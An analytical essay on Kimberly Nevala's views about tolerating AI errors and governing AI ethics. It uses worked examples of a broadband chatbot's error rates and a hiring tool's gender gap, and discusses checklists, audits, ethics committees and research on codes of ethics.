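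In her May 2021 column, which DBTA lists in *Articles by Kimberly Nevala*, Nevala wrote that errors will happen because neither data nor algorithms are perfect, even if an algorithm makes no more errors than a person would. An organisation needs to know "when, under what conditions, and at what frequency" they are likely. In January 2021, she had given teams several ways to respond. They can choose a simpler model or a less risky problem, add safety controls, set tighter limits on where the system operates, use the system only to advise people, or not let it make decisions at all.

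Her case against waiting goes too far where the January 2021 column treats "waiting for perfection" as another name for abandoning AI, since few cautious companies are waiting for perfection. The broadband company might postpone its chatbot for six months because it expects a better model, or because its policy pages contradict one another, and still accept that the chatbot will make some mistakes.

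### Two hundred wrong answers

Nevala wants a separate judgement for each application, and an example with invented figures shows why. Suppose the broadband company's chatbot produces 10,000 answers a month and gets 2% of them, or 200, wrong. If it drafts answers for trained staff who catch 90% of the errors, 20 wrong answers reach customers. If it answers customers directly, all 200 reach them. The model and its error rate are the same in both cases, so a committee that looked only at the error rate would miss this tenfold difference.

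If checking each answer takes a minute, staff would spend about 167 hours a month on it. They would also read 49 correct answers for every wrong one, which might make them careless, and the 90% would then fall.

Her question about conditions can lead to an arrangement that takes less staff time. Suppose that 1,000 of the answers concern refunds and that 150 of the 200 errors are among them. The chatbot then gets 15% of refund answers wrong but only about 0.6% of the rest. If staff take over refunds and the chatbot answers everything else unchecked, it will make 50 errors a month. At six minutes each, the refund questions take staff 100 hours. More wrong answers get through than under full checking, even before counting the staff's own mistakes on refunds, but the chatbot's remaining errors might be about opening hours instead of money.

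An organisation can only do this if it looks for its errors. On Pondering AI's *Keeping Science in Data Science with Patrick Hall*, Nevala recalled a survey in which roughly 73% of respondents trusted AI systems to make decisions. She thought fewer than 30% of those respondents had ever had to rethink or change a system in use. She wondered whether the systems were too simple to cause trouble or nobody was looking for it.

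### When to say no

Nevala's questions can lead a company to refuse a system, but she doesn't say which answers should lead to refusal. She treats criticism as a way to help the creator, which assumes that the work will continue. In 2024 she conceded that giving equal time to "Why not?" might not change the share of AI projects that are approved, but hoped it would raise the share that companies deploy "mindfully". Even her most restrictive option, taking decisions away from the machine, allows a project to go ahead in another form.

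MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, is more direct. One lesson in its *Lessons Learned* is headed "It's OK to Say No to Automation", and the general rule is that AI becomes less suitable the more an outcome should depend on human judgement. That rule would count against letting a chatbot decide on disconnections, but it still doesn't give a point at which to stop.

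A company could turn Nevala's error tolerance into a rule that can stop a use of AI by adding a suggestion from Hall, a data scientist and former colleague of hers at SAS. He told her that teams should write down a hypothesis about a model's real-world effect, test it, and not alter it afterwards to improve the results. The broadband company could decide before a trial to accept at most five wrong refund answers in every thousand. In the example the chatbot produces 150, so refunds stay with staff. The rule works only if the company sets the number before anyone has seen the results.

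Someone still has to choose the number, and her third question is too narrow for that. She asks how much risk the organisation will tolerate, but the customer is the one who loses the refund. In O'Reilly's summary, she says that employees, customers and partners need to accept mistakes and let organisations fix them. Customers can hardly agree to that if they don't know the error rate, or if every broadband company in their area uses a similar chatbot.

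Rejecting an AI system can also harm people. Robohub's *To err is algorithm* (2017) argues that many popular and useful services wouldn't be viable without fallible algorithms. If the broadband company's staff get 3% of answers wrong when working alone, they make 300 errors in 10,000 answers, so rejecting the chatbot because of its 200 errors would leave customers with 100 more. The number of errors isn't all that matters, since one employee's misunderstanding affects that employee's customers, while a chatbot may repeat the same mistake to everyone who asks. But a fair test compares the system with what people would otherwise get. Nevala suggested to Hall that AI might be "simultaneously overhyped and undervalued", with companies chasing magical results while overlooking dull back-office uses that would work.

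Fortune (2021) cites an Economist Intelligence Unit study in which as many as 60% of executives said their organisations had decided against working with an AI provider the year before because of concerns about responsibility. However, turning down one provider is easier than giving up the project, and the figure predates the rush into generative AI.

By 2024 Nevala was describing "incredible pressure" to put AI into every part of a business, some of it from fear of missing out and some from a sincere wish to get ahead or do the right thing. Her own warnings against waiting add a little to that pressure. Companies have reason to worry about competitors, because a rival whose chatbot halves its support costs can cut its prices. But a rival's launch shows only that its managers approved a system, and they may not have asked "Why not?" either. Stewart told Nevala of companies that cut staff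 because they expected to automate the work, then had to rehire some who knew how to handle the exceptions.

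## Ethics as a continuing practice, not a compliance checklist

A company worried about bias against women might add a checklist item to verify that gender is not an input. In her January 2021 column for DBTA, Nevala used this example to show how staff can complete a compliance task and miss the problem. Several algorithms had recently been found to be biased against women, often without having a field for gender. They used proxy variables, data that stand in for something else, such as the pronouns in a CV, salary, job title and promotion history. Nevala wanted teams to ask how else their data might represent gender, and whether gender was appropriate in that context.

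Suppose 300 men and 300 women apply for jobs at a company whose hiring tool isn't given their gender. The tool selects 40% of applicants who have held a senior title and 10% of the rest. If 200 of the men and 50 of the women have held such a title, it selects 90 men (30%) and 45 women (15%). The company can still truthfully tick a checklist box for equal treatment, because men and women with the same title history have the same chance of being selected.

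Whether the gap is unfair depends on things the calculation leaves out, such as whether the job needs senior experience and whether earlier employers promoted women fairly. But the company can't find the gap unless it knows which applicants are women. A team that took the checklist literally might have deleted the gender data, when it should have kept that data out of the model and used it to test the results.

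The example shows a problem with a bad item more than with checklists themselves. A checklist could just as easily include "Compare the shares of men and women selected", which would expose the gap. But somebody has to think of that item first, and it could still miss a problem that affects only older women. Madaio, Stark and colleagues warn in *AI Fairness Checklist* that people belong to overlapping groups, and that considering each group separately may obscure harm to people who belong to several.

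### Governed but not ethical

Someone also has to want to close the gap. Nevala's April 2022 point about rewards applies here, since unethical organisations have governance too. The hiring company may have a steering committee, a sign-off procedure and complete records. But if its managers earn bonuses for filling vacancies quickly and none for closing the gap between 30% and 15%, they will use that governance to hire faster.

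*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) found similar pressures in technology companies. The researchers interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI, and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars. Ethics workers found their colleagues mostly friendly. But product managers controlled time and money, launch dates came first, and careers depended on metrics such as revenue or monthly users. One intern's team had to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down. The intern never saw evidence that strong. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams.

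The researchers approached more than 150 people. Many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements, so those who agreed may not be typical. A bank or hospital with slower product cycles might also treat its ethics staff differently. Still, the interviews support Nevala's claim about rewards quite well.

Interviews with ethics workers give less support to another part of her 2021 column, where she prefers guidelines to constraints. She argues that strict rules let individuals pass responsibility to "the luckless owner of the rule book". The ethics workers, however, had no rules to rely on and depended on persuasion. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help engineers make a better product. Several wanted leaders to require early reviews and give ethics staff the authority to insist on changes before launch. When nobody had that authority, responsibility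 fell on whoever was willing to speak up. Interviewees said that people from marginalised backgrounds often faced the greatest personal risk.

### Five warning signs

In May 2022, in DBTA's *Governance*, Nevala gave five signs that an organisation asks questions but doesn't act on the answers.

Nevala first discusses reviews that consist only of preset questions. A factory's quality-control system, a credit model and a self-driving car raise different issues, and no questionnaire can cover every application. She had seen data governance programmes fail because they relied on supposedly exhaustive rules. At the hiring company, a questionnaire written for marketing software would probably include no questions about past promotions.

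The next sign is a predetermined outcome, which she also calls "proceed until tackled". She would ask what happens if a reviewer has a concern that is ethical but not legal, whether anyone can pause or scrap the project, and whether anyone ever has. If the default is to go ahead and there is no precedent for stopping, the process may be for show. Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks*, likewise want risk reviews to allow "getting to no". Their evidence is professional experience, mostly at Google, from which they collected the advice they found themselves repeating. A company whose formal reviews have never stopped a project may still take ethics seriously, since its teams may drop bad ideas earlier.

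Nevala uses her own dinner as an example of asking only "Why?" She had pizza again because she was hungry and didn't want to cook, and ignored the cost and how often she had eaten it that week. She again recommends asking "Why not?", which would make the hiring company consider the good applicants its recruiters will never meet.

Another sign is that one person or group asks or answers all the questions. The hiring company's data scientists can measure the gap, but someone in personnel is more likely to know that the firm used to promote few women. If they never meet, the data scientists may treat job title as a neutral measure of ability.

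The last sign is unclear accountability. Nevala asks what rights developers, product managers, risk managers, lawyers and the steering committee each have, and how staff can appeal a decision. Ali and colleagues interviewed a man who had started his company's AI ethics work and then left. He expected to be the one to spot problems around a launch, and to have no protection if he reported them. He said ethics workers often had to tell teams to cancel a launch, though they weren't senior enough to make that decision.

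These five signs are themselves a checklist, but they avoid the usual faults of one because most of them require an explanation, and the question about stopped projects requires an example.

### From principles to daily work

Nevala instead starts by linking each principle to an action. Her model is medicine, where respect for people is a principle, dignity and autonomy are the values behind it, and informed consent is the practice. Even then, a hospital has to decide who can consent, how much detail to give, whether reciting every possible side effect counts as communication, and whether anything can override consent. For AI, she suggests starting with rules such as telling consumers when an automated system has made a decision and letting them ask for human review. The hiring company could turn "equality" into a duty to compare selection rates before each release and have a named manager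 explain any large difference.

She argues against stopping at the principle because "emerging research" suggests that familiarity with a code of ethics doesn't in itself influence behaviour. She doesn't name the research, but the remark fits *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018). The ACM is a professional association for computing. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They told about half that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others that the ACM code was the backbone, and showed them a short version of it. Everyone then said how they would act in 11 situations.

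The code made no significant difference in any of the situations. In one, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write software that evades a test, as were 21 of the 56 who hadn't. Yet 100 of the 105 professionals thought ethical behaviour was important for success in an organisation.

This doesn't show that codes are useless. Participants saw the code briefly and then reported what they would do, which is different from working under a code for years. The comparison group had also heard about strong ethical standards, so the study compared a code with a general appeal to ethics. The groups were small enough that the study could have missed a modest effect. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies in other fields that found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code, and two that found no effect. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for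 Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites several studies for the firmer view that guidelines alone don't affect professionals' decisions. Nevala's claim, qualified by "in and of itself", is about as strong as the evidence supports.

In a statement from NC State (2018), Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers, asked what the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour if a code didn't. His own data suggest that knowing about real cases might help. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a diesel car's emissions only when it detected an official test. None of them would write the test-evading software, while 12 of the other 44 students would. Students who follow such news may already be more scrupulous, so knowing the story may not have caused the difference.

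If it did, that would favour Nevala's proposal for an "AI case reference". She compares it to case law, which shows how courts apply statutes to real disputes. A company would keep a file of acceptable and unacceptable uses of AI, with the reasoning about risks and trade-offs. Each team would then ask how its project differs from the precedent and what people have learned since. An entry on the hiring tool could record that job titles produced the gap, which fixes the team tried, and why it kept or abandoned the tool.

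Nevala still thought of precedents this way when she spoke to the AI ethicist Olivia Gambelin in Pondering AI's *Ethical by Design with Olivia Gambelin*. Gambelin was less sure that one tool would suit everyone. She said some companies need a training course and others need a framework built into governance software, depending on how their staff already make decisions. A company's precedents also differ from a court's, because courts usually hear both sides and publish their reasons, while a company writes its own file and can leave out embarrassing cases.

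### Committees and repeated reviews

Such precedents are useful only if someone raises them at the right time. Nevala recommends risk assessments and reviews by several departments at key stages of a project, because bias can come from the data, the design or the setting in which people use the system. Her idea of literacy is similarly broad, covering the basics of AI and business as well as the legal and social setting to which staff are accountable. She also recommends informal groups where staff can compare experiences across projects.

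In Nevala's full list of roles, an executive answers for ethics strategy, a steering committee approves the principles and funding, and ethics councils define detailed policies. Advisory groups follow new developments, "champions" write practical guides and settle day-to-day issues, internal auditors check applications against the standards, and specialists join project teams. She says the arrangement depends on a company's size and should use existing bodies where possible. A firm of twenty would need to give most of these duties to two or three people. The list doesn't specify who can stop a launch, although she raised the question of pausing or scrapping projects in May 2022.

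Nevala wants the reviews to continue because customers' behaviour, laws, technology and a company's priorities all change. Suppose the hiring company fixes its tool so that selection rates are equal. A year later it starts recruiting from an industry where few women have held senior titles, and the gap returns although the model hasn't changed. A review before the first launch could not have found this. Allison-Hope and colleagues recommend a register of the main risks that staff update over time, regular reviews of the safeguards, and a way for people to complain. They warn that a single assessment can be mistaken for the permanent truth.

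Someone must still decide how far a model can drift before it no longer serves the purpose its buyer agreed to. Ryan Carrier runs ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes rules for AI audits. He said in Pondering AI's *Auditing AI with Ryan Carrier* that no law sets this limit, so setting it is an ethical choice. He would give such choices to a standing ethics committee, independent of the committee that handles algorithmic risk, because developers have no training in making them.

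But Carrier sees the ethics committee as an adviser. He criticised the ethics board of Axon, the maker of Tasers, for resigning over a plan to put Tasers on drones. He thought the board should have explained the consequences to the chief executive, then accepted the company's decision or left quietly. Nevala said they could spend another hour on that alone. If an ethics committee can only advise, the answer to her question about who can stop a project must be someone else, and the company should name that person before a dispute begins.

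### Checklists that start a discussion

The Microsoft study that Nevala cites in 2021 is more favourable to checklists than her argument might suggest. For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues held 14 interviews and then 27 workshops with a total of 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. In the workshops, participants marked items on a draft checklist as easy or difficult and suggested changes. The draft covered six stages, from first imagining a system to changing it after launch.

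Madaio and colleagues share Nevala's dislike of yes/no items, which can make a complicated decision look like simple compliance. But they found that work on fairness often depended on a few passionate individuals, and practitioners thought a checklist could support those people and make the work routine. It would have to fit the team's existing process and have the organisation's support. Madaio and colleagues didn't test whether teams using the checklist built fairer systems, so their study is evidence about what practitioners want and fear.

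The paper also reviews how older professions have used checklists. Airline pilots skipped or combined items that seemed redundant, and so missed critical actions. Some surgeons at first refused to use checklists. Structural engineers use theirs to ensure that the right people have met and discussed the risks, many of which nobody can know in advance. The researchers consider this the best model for AI ethics. In her 2022 column, Nevala concedes that a checklist "can make sure the discussion happens".

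A general list needs adapting before it can do that. Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* that fairness resources designed for every use can lack the relevance or detail a team needs. For the hiring tool, an item about "stakeholders" should name rejected applicants, and one about "data" should mention job titles.

### What outsiders can verify

Checklists, audits and binding rules let an outsider verify whether a company complied, an advantage that Nevala's columns underplay. A rejected applicant can't inspect a team's critical thinking. If the tool that rejected them turns out to be biased, the company can sincerely claim that its staff thought hard about fairness, and nobody can show otherwise. Nevala came close to admitting this when she told Gambelin that ambiguity is both the strength and the weakness of decisions based on values.

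Carrier argues that audits are needed because people under pressure leave controls unfinished. Most of them mean well, he says, but they get busy, or their boss wants something by next week. They finish the controls when they know that someone independent will check. The auditor can't also have advised the company on compliance, because "you can't grade your own homework". His example is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron and also advised it on moving risks off its balance sheet. Carrier has an interest in promoting audits, since his organisation writes certification rules, but his point about independence doesn't depend on that. By his standard, the internal auditors on Nevala's list are useful but not sufficient.

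Nevala liked the idea of an audit as "a proactive governance strategy", something a company does to protect its business before a regulator requires it. That fits her 2021 view that compliance is "minimum table stakes", because consumers and society expect more than the law requires. She objects only to treating compliance as sufficient.

Audits have the same weakness as checklists if the auditor asks the wrong question. An auditor who checked only that the hiring tool had no gender field would certify it. Nevala raised a related worry with Carrier by quoting the AI researcher Rumman Chowdhury, who sees too little rigour in AI testing and fears "a false hope of remedy". Carrier agreed. Companies can also ignore good audits. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of auditors had made recommendations that nobody implemented. Lawfare describes a newer proposal from AVERI, a non-profit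 founded by a former OpenAI employee, to assess whole organisations as well as their models. Its levels of assurance rise from basic transparency to verification strict enough for a treaty. Assessing the whole organisation is closer to Nevala's interest in how a company makes decisions.

More procedure can also make things worse. Ravit Dotan, an AI ethics researcher, studied ethics washing with 32 participants and described the results in Pondering AI's *Reframing Responsible AI with Ravit Dotan*. She treats it as a form of "decoupling", a gap between what an organisation says and what it does. Large companies typically had policies, forms and review committees. Some staff found this process so burdensome that they avoided it by presenting new features as part of old ones. Other companies had built such elaborate frameworks that they stopped adopting AI. Some small companies did good work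 but wrote nothing down, so they risked losing it as they grew. Others wrote documents mainly for outsiders, and one company, an extreme case, never intended to follow its own. Dotan is careful not to generalise from so few participants.

These findings give reason to doubt that a binding process will solve the problem, but they don't support unrecorded judgement either. Dotan would start small, with the units that care most, and build processes that help them. Nevala agreed. As a consultant, she had seen that a small project can show how an organisation really works before it extends the method elsewhere. She also remembered data governance programmes with a thick "dusty binder" that never left the shelf while basic data problems continued. She said assessors should look at outcomes and activities as much as at documents.

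An outside auditor could start with her second warning sign by asking how many reviews had led the hiring company to change, pause or drop a project, and reading the records of a few. The auditor could also ask for quarterly selection rates by gender and ask what staff did when the gap widened. A company could falsify all of this, but that would be harder and riskier than publishing a set of principles.
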